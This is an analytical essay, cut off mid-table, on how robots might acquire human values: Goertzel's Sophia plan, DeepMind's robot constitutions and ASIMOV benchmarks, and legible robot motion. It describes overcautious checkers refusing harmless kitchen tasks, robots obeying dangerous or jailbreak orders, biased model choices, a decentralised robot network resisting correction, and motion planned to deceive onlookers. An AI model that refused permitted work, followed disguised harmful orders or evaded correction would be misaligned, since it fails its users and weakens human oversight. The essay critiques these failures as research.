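In October 2017 Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen, becoming the first country to give a robot that status, according to Korosec's *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (2017). The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin announced the award while moderating a panel at an investment conference in Riyadh, with Sophia on stage. Oman Observer's *Saudi first to grant a robot citizenship* (2017) reports that Sophia thanked the kingdom. The conference was meant to attract foreign investors, according to WGBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017). One of the crown prince's projects was Neom, a planned $500 billion city that would have more robots than people.

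Many people found the gesture insulting. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi mother, told Reuters that it "hit a sore spot" because her daughter did not have citizenship. Others joked online that the robot might have more rights than the country's women, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017). The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson asked how it would affect people to think that "you can have a citizen that you can buy". Goertzel replied that the robot's rights had gone along with more rights for humans in Saudi Arabia, such as permission for women to drive. The two happened at about the same time, but that doesn't show one helped the other.

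The award also had little legal substance. A month later, Hanson Robotics was still waiting for documents and for a discussion of what citizenship would mean for a robot. Goertzel's plan called for a great many similar robots, but a spokesperson told Quartz that the citizen was the whole "entity and concept of Sophia" and that an identical second robot would not have its own identity.

### From complicated values to a million robots

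Goertzel set out the plan in an essay on the website of Hanson Robotics. In outline, he argues:

1. AI is on its way to human-level intelligence and beyond, and governments will not stop it.
2. An AI without human values might do things that make sense to it but seem terribly wrong to most people.
3. Nobody can reduce human values to a list of rules, because they are a complex system of behaviour, responses and ways of thinking.
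4. A brain-computer interface might one day let a machine read people's judgements directly from their brains, but nobody knows when the technology will be ready.
5. The only other way he can see is for AI to share social and emotional situations with people in which somebody has to make a real value judgement.
6. People will bond with a robot that makes eye contact, recognises their emotions, mirrors their expressions and has an appealing character.
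7. So companies should put huge numbers of these robots into homes and offices, and connect them so that each can use what the others learn.

Once the AI had learned basic values this way, it could extend them by other means, including expert rules, though Goertzel would prefer it to draw its own inferences from data.

In one of his examples, a household robot sees a child's reaction when the family cat drags in an injured bird, and perhaps someone asks the robot to help. In another, it sees a parent respond when one child hits another. In a third, set in a hospital, an old man phones a relative and tells her something delusional, and a nurse asks the robot to explain to him, calmly and firmly, what is real. The robot could learn from the patient as well as the nurse.

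Like Cog's builders, Goertzel expected people to teach a human-shaped robot much as they teach each other. He told the podcast that he wanted to raise AI as people raise children, who learn kindness by doing kind things alongside their parents.

He argues that a phone would not do because people put their phones away or use them for something else. A phone also cannot walk about, pick things up to inspect them, or give people the feeling of being with someone like themselves. The practical points are mostly right, since a phone in a handbag would miss the bird. But they support using any machine that stays in the room and can move, including one on wheels with a single arm, and only the feeling of being with someone like oneself favours a human shape.

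In Schmidt's interview, Goertzel spoke of a million simpler "sisters" of Sophia that would collect data from their conversations. The plan in the essay involves millions of robots in billions of situations. A million robots that each witnessed one instructive incident a day would reach a billion in a little under three years. That quantity is plausible if somebody can build and sell the robots. By 2020, however, Goertzel was saying that the first principle of robotics is that "the robot is always broken", and that he had temporarily set aside many of his hopes for Sophia.

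### What the Loving AI experiments measured

The essay presents one project, Loving AI, as a step towards the plan. Its team programmed Sophia to guide people through meditation and treat them warmly. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot study with ten people in Hong Kong. Each participant wore a heart monitor and talked to the robot one-on-one for 10 to 15 minutes while someone filmed the session. They answered the same questionnaires about mood, love and resilience before and after the conversation. On average, they reported more loving feelings, especially towards robots, and a better mood, and their heart rates fell. The study had no matched control group, and the team called the results "preliminary and inconclusive".

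One participant said he had a transcendent experience during a session in which Sophia did very little. The software stalled for eight minutes while he was meditating. The team had programmed the robot the night before to copy people's blinks, so it closed its eyes when he closed his. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the experience might have been less profound without the fault. Kismet had also held its visitors' attention without any understanding.

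A larger study followed. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a workshop paper from 2018, report two experiments:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 26 | 35 |
| Length of conversation | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Partner | Sophia | Sophia, a face on a screen, or a voice alone |
| Feelings of love | Rose (p < 0.002) | Rose (p < 0.05) |
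| Unconditional love | Rose (p < 0.02) | Rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | Rose (p < 0.005) | No significant change |
| Heart-rate variability | Rose (p < 0.02) | Not measured |

(A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the conversation had no effect.)

These changes are probably real, but the robot may not have caused them. Someone who sits quietly and meditates for 15 minutes may well feel calmer and kinder without a robot. Neither experiment included people who meditated alone, with a recording, or with a human teacher. The participants also answered the same questions about love twice within about an hour, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

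The second experiment does allow a comparison between a face and a voice. With the voice alone, feelings of love stayed flat and unconditional love hardly rose. With the robot, unconditional love rose significantly (p < 0.05), and with the face on the screen the rise was close to significant (p < 0.07). Mossbridge and colleagues take this as evidence that the technology itself produced the effect. But each group had only about a dozen people, and the reported results compare each group with its own starting point, not with the other groups. If the finding holds up, it supports giving the AI a visible face, which a phone can show. It gives almost no support for a physical body, because the face on the screen did about as well as the robot.

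A neural network also classified the participants' emotions from video. In its ratings, anger and disgust declined during the conversations but sadness increased, and people whose faces it rated sadder after meditating reported a greater increase in love. They may have been moved, or the network may have mistaken relaxed faces for sad ones, since it chose the right emotion out of seven only 63% of the time in its validation test.

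These measurements were all of people, and neither paper tests whether the robot learned anything about human values. Its design makes that unlikely, because two writers had composed the meditations and conversations, and the software selected from them. Julia Mossbridge, who led the project, says in an account published by Big Think that the team used "a lot of rules". Her favourite was that the robot should mirror every emotion except anger and disgust. Sophia's kindness in these sessions therefore came from written lines and rules, the method that Goertzel rejects in his essay as a way to give AI values. In *Building What We Struggle to Be*, Mossbridge describes the robot as close to a perfect mirror, which can move people deeply without acquiring any values from them.

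To test the plan itself, researchers would have to examine the robot's moral judgment. They could record how it judged a set of moral problems, let it spend six months in people's homes, and then give it new problems. An identical system would learn from written accounts of the same six months. If the robot judged better than the second system, Goertzel would have evidence that sharing the experience taught it more than reading about it would have.

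### Does watching people teach a machine what they value?

Suppose that the robot is in the room and records everything. It still sees only what people do, and their actions depend on their beliefs as well as their values. A simple model from decision theory has a person choose the action a with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · V(o)

Here P(o | a) is how likely the person thinks outcome o is after action a, and V(o) is how much they value that outcome. The robot observes the action a and must infer V from it, but many combinations of P and V lead to the same choice.

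Goertzel's nurse example shows that a robot can imitate people without identifying the values behind their behavior. One nurse cares only about keeping a delusional patient calm. She corrects his delusion because she thinks this calms him 70% of the time, while playing along works only 50% of the time. Another nurse thinks playing along works better, but she corrects him too because she values honesty more than calm. If new research showed that playing along is more calming, the first nurse would start playing along and the second would not, and the robot would have no basis for deciding whom to follow.

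Watching the same nurse with many patients would narrow the possibilities, because the robot would probably see her choose between honesty and calm when the two conflicted. It could also ask her why. Goertzel wants robots to take part and give advice, which makes his plan better than simple observation because people would have chances to correct them. However, the nurse would explain her reasons in words, which other systems can learn from without having been in the hospital.

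People also act against their own values. A parent who sees one child hit another may hit them both, then regret it all evening. A robot that assumes people value whatever they do would learn that hitting children is acceptable. It needs some way to recognise the parent's regret and give it more weight than the hitting, which already requires a good deal of moral understanding.

Even perfect knowledge of human values would not be enough, because an AI could know them without sharing them, just as a swindler may understand what a lonely pensioner cares about. Goertzel writes of AI "absorbing" values, which could mean knowing them or sharing them. His comparison with children assumes that the learner will come to care, but children are born with a need for affection and approval that an artificial network doesn't have unless its designers build in something similar. The bonding in his plan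 is mostly the person's attachment to the robot, and the Loving AI results concern only that attachment.

### Whose values would the robots learn?

Goertzel told Schmidt that some AIs would work as bank clerks and shop greeters, but that others needed to work with nurses, doctors and social workers to absorb the benevolent side of human values. He also doubted that human values were good enough, because humans kill most of the species they consider inferior and keep a few in zoos, and a much more intelligent AI with the same values might do that to us. He therefore wants AI to be more benevolent than people usually are, closer to Gandhi than to Donald Trump.

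This is a sensible worry, but it changes the plan. If the robots should learn more from nurses than from salesmen, someone has already decided which human values are right. That person has to act on the decision, either by choosing where to send the robots or by writing instructions about which lessons count. The plan avoided rules because good values are hard to describe, but choosing good teachers raises the same difficulty.

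Buyers would decide where the robots worked. When Schmidt asked what Sophia could do beyond entertainment, Goertzel mentioned car dealers who wanted robots to attract customers, banks that wanted greeters, and a Chinese restaurant chain that wanted waiters. Companies were paying $100,000 for an appearance by Sophia. A company that needed to pay for a million robots would have good reason to serve these buyers first, and many of the robots would then learn how people behave when someone is trying to sell them something.

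Households also disagree. One family would rescue the bird, while another, on a farm, would let the cat kill it. The shared network has to combine these two lessons somehow. If it averages them, the robot may suit neither family, and if it follows the majority, it will teach minorities that their values are mistakes. It could keep separate values for each home, but then it would only be learning each family's preferences, and the system as a whole still wouldn't have learned whether rescuing the bird is right.

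### Have language models already learned values from text?

Goertzel wrote the essay when chatbots were poor. In 2020 he had Sophia's chatbot talk with one of Facebook's for several weeks. Facebook's chatbot produced more varied sentences but rambled, and he concluded that neither understood what it was talking about. At the time, it was reasonable to doubt that a machine could learn much about values from text.

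That doubt is now hard to maintain. A current language model, told about the cat and the bird, can suggest shutting the cat away, putting the bird in a dark box and comforting the child, and can explain why each matters. Its training text includes many accounts of such incidents by people who were there. Developers also train these models on people's judgements of which answers are better, so the models learn something about what people approve of, though without living among them. Text and ratings can therefore teach a machine a good deal about what people value, and the "only way" premise is false if it is about knowing human values.

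The premise is stronger if it is about conduct. In Robocurve's September test, Astra tried to carry out dozens of dangerous orders. Its general knowledge should have been enough to identify what was wrong with them, but evidently didn't govern what it did with the arms. This supports Goertzel's view that values need to operate in practice, but it doesn't show that emotional bonds would help. Developers could try training the model to refuse such orders, or have it check them against written rules, as Google DeepMind does with its robot constitutions. Those rules can be short because the model has already learned what words like "harm" usually mean, which also weakens Goertzel's case against lists.

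Goertzel has kept to a version of his view. Big Innovation Centre's *Ben Goertzel INNOVATORS BOARD* (2023) reports that he stressed the importance of linking AI with human minds and bodies so that robots acquire human values "at a deeper level". "At a deeper level" is easier to defend than "only", but it needs an example of what a robot could do as a result, such as keeping to its values under pressure that would make a model trained on text abandon them.

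Bonding does not require a robot either. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research on companion chatbots, whose users form attachments that resemble those between people. If emotional connection transfers values, millions of people already supply it through their phones, at a small fraction of the price of a humanoid.

### One mind in many bodies

Goertzel wanted the robots to pool their lessons in an online "mindcloud". Each robot could then immediately pass on what it had learned, whereas people can share ethical insights only slowly, through language. The mindcloud would run on SingularityNET, a decentralised network he co-founded. According to the essay, one advantage is that no government or large company could easily suppress the system or take it over.

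Pooling what the robots learn makes it possible for all of them to go wrong at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot concludes, from its time with people, that it should lie to old people whenever the truth upsets them. If a million robots learn separately, about 10,000 will reach that conclusion, and their owners can see that the other 990,000 behave differently. If all the robots share one set of values and the chance is still 1%, there is a 99% chance that none of them will reach it and a 1% chance that all of them will, so the average is still 10,000.

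Shared learning might reduce the 1%, because the peculiarities of one household would have little influence among a million. But it would not remove errors that all the robots share. For example, if their software mistakes relaxed faces for sad ones, a million robots will make that error more consistently than one robot would.

Goertzel raised a similar danger when The Verge asked him about Sophia's citizenship. He imagined someone printing a crowd of robots with voting rights. If they all worked the same way, he said, the result would be "a dictatorship by robots". Robots that take their values from one mindcloud would also work much the same way, whether or not they could vote.

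If the robots went wrong, someone would have to correct them, and the network's resistance to outside control would make that harder. *Alignment Is Not Enough* recounts that Italian regulators banned the companion app Replika in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief. The regulators could do this because a company ran the app. The paper also cites a Harvard Business School study which found that the company's changes to the chatbot's personality had harmed users' mental health. Correcting a million beloved robots might therefore hurt their owners even when the correction was right, and some owners would resist it.

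Goertzel's best reply is that central control also has dangers. A government that can halt a network of robots in people's bedrooms may also be able to spy through them, and a company could use them to sell things to people who trust them. He told Schmidt that he did not want military agencies or the largest companies to govern AI. Decentralised software can also be corrected. Linux, his favourite example, has no single owner, and its developers constantly repair it. But a repair reaches only the computers whose owners install it. Nobody could stop an entire decentralised mindcloud. It would be safer if every owner could stop their own robot, refuse an update or return to an earlier version, but the essay doesn't describe such an arrangement.

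The robots' bodies add to the risk. An AI with bad values that runs only on computers has to act through people, or through machines that people control. If it also controlled a million household robots, it could lock doors, withhold medicine or injure the people in its care, who in Goertzel's examples include children and the sick. The plan would give the AI this physical power before anyone knew whether it had learned the right values. Goertzel admitted to Schmidt that there is no scientific basis for predicting that AI will turn out well, and said his optimism was a feeling.

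An advocate could answer that this is a reason to start early. While robots are weak and their AI is limited, the AI makes small mistakes that people can correct, and it can learn values before it becomes powerful. Robots also add little now to what a capable AI could do without them. It could send messages, move money or hire people over the internet, whereas the humanoids in Artificial Analysis's simulation could not put laundry into a washing machine.

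The answer is persuasive for now, but it will become less so as robots' hands improve, which most of the industry is working towards. It also depends on keeping the robots weak until someone has tested their values, and a company with a million customers would be under pressure to make them stronger sooner. Designers could limit the damage with an off switch and force limits that work independently of the shared software, but owners would still have to be willing to switch off a robot designed to make them love it.

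## Google DeepMind's robot constitutions: values written in plain language

Goertzel wanted robots to learn values by living with people because he thought nobody could reduce those values to rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have instead tried writing rules, in lists they call robot constitutions. An owner or a regulator can read such a list, object to a rule and ask for a change, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

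### From Asimov's laws to AutoRT

The idea comes from fiction. In the 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot must not injure a person or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In the story, the second and third laws conflict when a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. Speedy runs in circles because the second law pushes it forward and the third pushes it back. It stops only when a man puts himself in danger, which triggers the first law.

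For a long time engineers had no way to program such laws into robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists who complained in 2009 that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this obstacle, because a developer can paste a rule into the model's instructions.

Google wrote a plain-language constitution for AutoRT, a system for collecting robot training data (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). Over seven months, 53 robots worked in four office buildings and chose their own tasks. One person typically watched three to five robots, too many to approve every move. One model described the images from a robot's camera, and a language model proposed tasks that fitted the constitution. In a further pass, a language model either chose a method for each task or gave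 a reason to reject it.

The constitution adapted Asimov's laws and added practical rules. Safety rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Other rules covered the robot's physical limits. For example, it had only one arm, so it should not try to open a fridge and pick up a drink. Most of these rules are closer to operating instructions than to values. Ahn and colleagues warned that even a well-instructed model does not guarantee safety, and they kept conventional robot safeguards.

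### How a picture becomes a rule

People wrote AutoRT's rules by hand, so the list covered only the dangers they had thought of. Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover rare dangers too, so they used AI models to generate examples of them.

The researchers began with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The researchers compare this process to having nightmares, which may help people rehearse for danger. Gemini then made up several situations for each picture, with good, bad and neutral orders for each situation. An order to pick up a chainsaw from a table and cut off one of the table's legs may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.

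In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." The best method for turning thousands of these rules into a constitution was to go through them one by one, adding a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

A model could then amend the rules. It invented a case where a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to handle it, and looked for another case. Asimov's first law, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

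The researchers used injury reports to create test questions, and the same method could also produce rules. The reports came from a database of visits to about 100 American emergency departments, which has 338,265 cases for 2023. Gemini turned the brief notes into scenes, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline, and generated actions that would make an injury more or less likely. One of the actions that raised the risk was forgetting to use the mandoline's guard.

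### Checking an order in the kitchen

Suppose a robot is cooking for someone and is ordered to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The checking model gets the constitution, a picture of the kitchen, a sentence about the robot's job and the order. It then answers whether the order violates the constitution.

In Sermanet and colleagues' example, Gemini answered yes, citing the rule "I should identify and address potential hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity", and proposed turning off the stove first. Because the answer cited the rule, an owner who disagreed would know which one to change.

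The researchers propose putting this check in a separate "safety brain" between the model that plans and the software that moves the robot. Someone who tricked the planner would also have to trick the checker. They did not build the whole system, but they tried the check on seven driving situations in which attackers had got a model to order something dangerous, such as hitting a pedestrian. With any of several constitutions, the checker caught all seven. It also caught all seven with no constitution when the researchers told it to reason in steps and treat the scene as real. The experiment is therefore better evidence for having a second model check the first than for giving the checker a constitution.

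### What the ASIMOV benchmark measured

To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Its evaluation questions have five parts:

| Part | Where the questions come from | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures | Home and office scenes with an added danger | 789 |
| Manual pictures | Everyday scenes in which the answer depends on the image | 0 |
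| Injuries | Emergency department records | 163 |
| Dilemmas from rules | Cases invented while amending rules | 35 |
| Dilemmas from fiction | A model's recollections of science fiction | 153 |

The collection, including its training questions, contains 2.9 million actions to judge, but people judged only 1,140. They voted on whether each action was undesirable, and a constitution's score is how often the model agreed with them. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that different workplaces, such as a hospital and a factory, or different cultures might want different answers, and that the votes did not cover such differences.

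They tested 339 constitutions in two modes. In the adversarial mode, the instructions told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to stick strictly to its constitution if it had one. This imitates a model that someone has corrupted. Some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
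| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Google's headline figure is the 84.3% average. A household would care more about the normal mode, where the same constitution scored only 4.1 percentage points higher than no constitution. If every human judgement counts equally, that is a gain of about 47 answers out of 1,140, compared with about 17 for Asimov's laws. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of a constitution. The model without one had to answer a vaguer question, whether the action was undesirable, and with 339 lists to choose from, some of the best one's lead will be due to luck.

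An accuracy of 88% would also be awkward in a home. If 10 in every 1,000 orders were dangerous, and the check were right about 88% of both dangerous and harmless orders, it would stop about 9 dangerous orders, let one through, and block about 119 harmless ones. An owner who saw 13 pointless refusals for every useful one would soon look for a way to turn the check off. The benchmark contains many more bad orders than a normal household would give, and probably harder cases, so real error rates could be much lower. But a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a robot refuses too much or too little.

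### Reading the rules and predicting the robot

The constitution with the highest average score has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Few owners would read it, which defeats much of the purpose of writing it in plain language. The 32-rule version is about one twenty-fourth as long and scores only two points lower, so a constitution can be readable without being much worse.

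A more serious problem is that the text states what its makers want, but the robot's behavior depends on how the model interprets it. Comparing the two modes gives a rough measure of the difference, because a checker that relied only on the written rules would give the same answers in both. In the adversarial mode, agreement fell by about 7 points with the 128 generated rules, 20 with Asimov's laws, and more than 27 with "Good Person". It also fell from 64.8% to 37.7% with a one-line constitution called "No Rules", and most of that change must have come from the model, since this constitution presumably leaves nothing to violate.

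Some reliance on the model's own values is unavoidable, because no one can apply a word like "harm" without some idea of what is bad. Specific rules depend less on those values. A model with corrupted values can still tell whether a robot has left a fenced area. But a robot in a home also needs general rules, and two robots with the same general rules and different models may behave differently.

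Citing a rule also doesn't prove that the rule had any effect. Gemini might have flagged the unattended stove without the fire rule. A researcher could test this by deleting the rule and asking again. If the answer stayed the same, the rule was not what stopped the robot.

Sermanet and colleagues reply that a shared text gives different models a common standard, which may matter most for small, fast models that know less about safety. Another reply is that a published rule gives outsiders something to test the robot against, even if the model doesn't obey it. If the maker promises that its robot won't leave a stove unattended, anyone with the robot can test this.

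### What the model brings to the rules

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested what language models choose without such a constitution. They gave GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, sentences to complete about what a robot should do, such as how far it should stand from a certain person. For each prompt, they measured the probability of every possible answer and took the most probable one as the robot's choice. Between prompts, they changed only the description of the person, by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

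The models' answers changed with the description of the person. GPT-3.5 gave low trust to people described as blind or paralysed, and Mistral rated Muslims and Palestinians as high security risks. In a task to predict whose office would be dirty, a word that many Roma consider a slur produced a worse answer than the neutral word for the same people. Both models also tended to give low rescue priority to some socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people.

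Azeem and colleagues also gave models open-ended requests that were dangerous, violent or unlawful. Every model they tested failed, and the accepted requests included taking away someone's mobility aid.

These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The experiment still shows a weakness in checking one action at a time. A robot that stands two metres from autistic visitors and one metre from everyone else is discriminating, but a checker that sees only one visitor can't detect this, because standing two metres from someone breaks no sensible rule on its own. A rule against discrimination would not solve the problem. Someone would have to repeat the same request with different people, as Azeem and colleagues did, or search the robot's records for a pattern.

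### When two rules apply

One constitution that Gemini generated tells a robot not to hesitate to call for help when a situation becomes unsafe. It also tells the robot to obtain consent before doing anything. If an old man falls in his kitchen and tells the robot not to call an ambulance, the robot can't follow both rules, even though the method that assembled the list was supposed to exclude conflicting rules.

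Amendments can settle cases like this by adding an exception for emergencies. But the next case may be a man who is badly hurt and has refused treatment in writing, which would require a further exception. Adding detail does not always improve a constitution. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one list of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

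Human laws conflict too, and people live with them because courts and common sense fill the gaps. Sermanet and colleagues likewise expect a constitution to work alongside the model's common sense, and they want people to edit it for each setting. This is a good defence of constitutions as one part of a safety system, but it also supports much of Goertzel's point, because the written rules cannot contain everything the robot needs to know about values.

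A robot can also ask a person when it is unsure. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, partly to measure how models handle uncertainty. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks for human help. Asking works well if the robot is holding a vase and doesn't know where to put it, but the man on the kitchen floor may not have time for the robot to find someone else to ask.

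### From descriptions to live scenes

Most ASIMOV questions describe the situation in words, but a real robot has to recognize for itself, for example, that the object on a chopping board is a hand.

Sermanet and colleagues tried this by connecting their checker to a video call. A user told it to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board, so the words alone did not reveal the danger. The checker allowed a knife on a banana and rejected a knife on a hand. At other times it refused to let the user cut a banana, on the grounds that bananas are fragile, or an egg, on the grounds that eggs are living things. The researchers consider the egg refusal a moral disagreement rather than a mistake, but refusing to cut a banana is clearly a mistake for a kitchen robot.

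Tests by Robocurve, whose robot arms also took dangerous orders from Astra, suggest that poor vision makes the problem much worse. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when researchers blurred the camera images. In one test, a baby doll lay next to a baguette and the robot was told to stab the object that wasn't the bread. A model that recognised the doll as a doll could reasonably conclude that nobody would get hurt, so this test is less damning than it sounds. The effect of blurring is harder to dismiss, because a checker can't apply a rule about babies if it can't detect a baby.

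Google's newest results come from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of dangerous orders disguised as harmless ones, which it released with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the orders, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for what appears to be the same test, with 1,500 prompts. All these figures come from Google, and no outsider has verified them.

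The improvement is large in both accounts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each new trick has an independent 0.5% chance of working, about 140 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success. At 1.2%, it takes about 58 attempts. Neither account attributes the improvement to a written constitution, and it may simply reflect a better model.

Infobae also reports that the new system reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts. In Google's tests, safe completion of tasks rose by 43% with people nearby and by 33% with obstacles nearby. Without the original rates, these percentages do not show how often the robot is still unsafe. Checking during the action is still the right approach, because an order to carry a pan of hot oil may be safe until a child runs into the room. The check also has to be fast, but UA.News notes that the model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay, and a constitution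 as long as a novel would add more.

### One constitution for many bodies

The proposal doesn't require a human-shaped robot. AutoRT used one-armed robots on wheels, and the checker in the video call had no robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls both the humanoid Apollo 2, which has five-fingered hands, and a platform with two-fingered grippers. A rule against pointing a running chainsaw at someone works equally well for both.

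A robot's body affects which rules it needs. One generated constitution includes a rule against putting fingers into small gaps, which doesn't apply to a robot that grips with suction cups. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a factory adding a rule that robots must freeze when people are near. Designers of a walking humanoid would have to decide which balancing movements that rule allows.

The injury records are about human bodies mainly because people are the ones who get hurt. A robot of any shape can learn from them that a wet floor is dangerous to schoolchildren. A written constitution therefore weakens the claim that AI needs a humanlike body to learn human values, at least where those values can be put into words. But it does little to help a visitor who has never read it tell whether the robot is about to reach for the knife or the bread.

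## Showing what a robot intends: movement, displays and the IEEE transparency standard

A visitor who finds a humanoid at the kitchen counter may want to know its goal, such as whether it is reaching for the bread or the knife. She may also want to know its state, which includes whether it has detected her, whether it has a fault and whether a person is controlling it from a distance. And she may wonder about its values, meaning what it puts first when finishing the sandwich conflicts with keeping clear of a child. No single method reveals all of these:

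| What she has to go on | Goal | State | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement designed to be readable | Yes, often early | No | No |
| A live display of the robot's decisions | Yes | Partly | Only its order of priorities |
| Indicator lights, such as those on 1X's NEO that show a remote operator is in control | No | Yes | No |
| The robot's answer to "why did you do that?" | After the action | Sometimes | Only as the robot describes them |
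| The maker's written rules | No | No | What the maker intends |

### A path that gives away the goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of movement. A movement is predictable if an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect its path. It is legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the path. Because these inferences run in opposite directions, a movement can do well on one property and badly on the other.

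Suppose a robot is reaching for bread that lies near a knife. The most predictable path is a straight line, but its start looks much like the start of a reach for the knife. If the robot swings its hand out on the bread's side, the path is less predictable, but an observer can tell sooner that it is reaching for the bread.

The model assumes that onlookers expect robots to move efficiently. For each object, it calculates how much of a detour the robot has made if that object is the goal. Let S be the point where the hand started, Q the point it has reached and G a possible goal. The detour is

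d(G) = C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)

where C is the cost of the path so far and V is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The onlooker's probability for G is then

P(G | path so far) = P(G) · e^(−d(G)) / Σ P(G′) · e^(−d(G′))

Here P(G) is how likely G seemed before the hand moved, and the sum covers every object the robot might be reaching for.

In one example, the bread is 60 centimetres ahead of the hand and 15 to the left, and the knife is 60 ahead and 15 to the right. Both are equally likely targets at first, and every 5 centimetres of travel counts as one unit. A hand halfway along the straight line to the bread has made no detour if it is reaching for the bread, and a detour of 6.6 centimetres, or 1.32 units, if it is reaching for the knife. Since e^(−1.32) is about 0.27, the probability that the target is the bread is 1 / 1.27, or 79%.

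If the hand curves to the left, it might pass through a point 15 centimetres ahead and 15 to the left, and then a second point 30 ahead and 20 to the left. By the second point, it has made a detour of 5.6 centimetres if it is reaching for the bread, but 21.3 if it is reaching for the knife. The probability that it is reaching for the bread is then 96%.

| Distance forward | Bread, straight path | Bread, curved path |
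|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 15 cm | 62% | 86% |
| 30 cm | 79% | 96% |

The curved path is only about 9% longer. To score a whole movement lasting T seconds, Dragan and colleagues average the probability of the true goal over time and give early moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

The weighting makes sense because a warning is worth little once the hand has reached the knife.

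In their user study, people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each heading for one of two targets. Viewers rated how well a path matched what they expected, or stopped the video when they thought they knew the target. The results supported the model and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. The formula doesn't refer to arms or a face, so a robot of any shape can use it.

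The formula can also fail when a movement is too exaggerated. If the hand swung a metre to the left, the formula would make it almost certain that the bread was the goal, but a real visitor would probably think the robot was after something else or had broken down. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration made the goal clearer to novice viewers up to a point, beyond which they became confused and less confident. The researchers therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one.

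Legible movement also seems to help people who work with a robot rather than watch a film of one. In the thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that when a robot moved predictably and legibly, people performed better in a physical task they shared with it, found the work more fluent and trusted the robot more. Dragan also extends the mathematics from choosing the path that best reveals a robot's goal to choosing one that deceives people by suggesting the wrong goal.

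Many current humanoids don't plan their arm movements this way. Figure's robots learned from films of people doing chores, and someone making a bed alone has no reason to exaggerate their movements. Such a robot may well move predictably, but its developers would probably have to train it separately to move legibly. Even then, the visitor would learn only that the robot was reaching for the knife, not whether it was going to slice the bread with it.

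### A display of the robot's decisions

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed people a robot's decisions directly. Their robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle with a moving sensor head that searched a space for people. It chose what to do from six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that activated it. The highest-ranked drive was sleep, although its priority started low and rose with time. The others, in descending order, were protecting the motors, scanning ahead while moving, detecting a human, avoiding an obstacle and roaming. A screen showed the drives as labelled boxes and highlighted whichever was active.

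In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and about half of them saw the display beside it. In a second experiment, 55 adults watched the robot in a pen at a science centre, where the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Viewers then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. A researcher who didn't know which group each viewer was in scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

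| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
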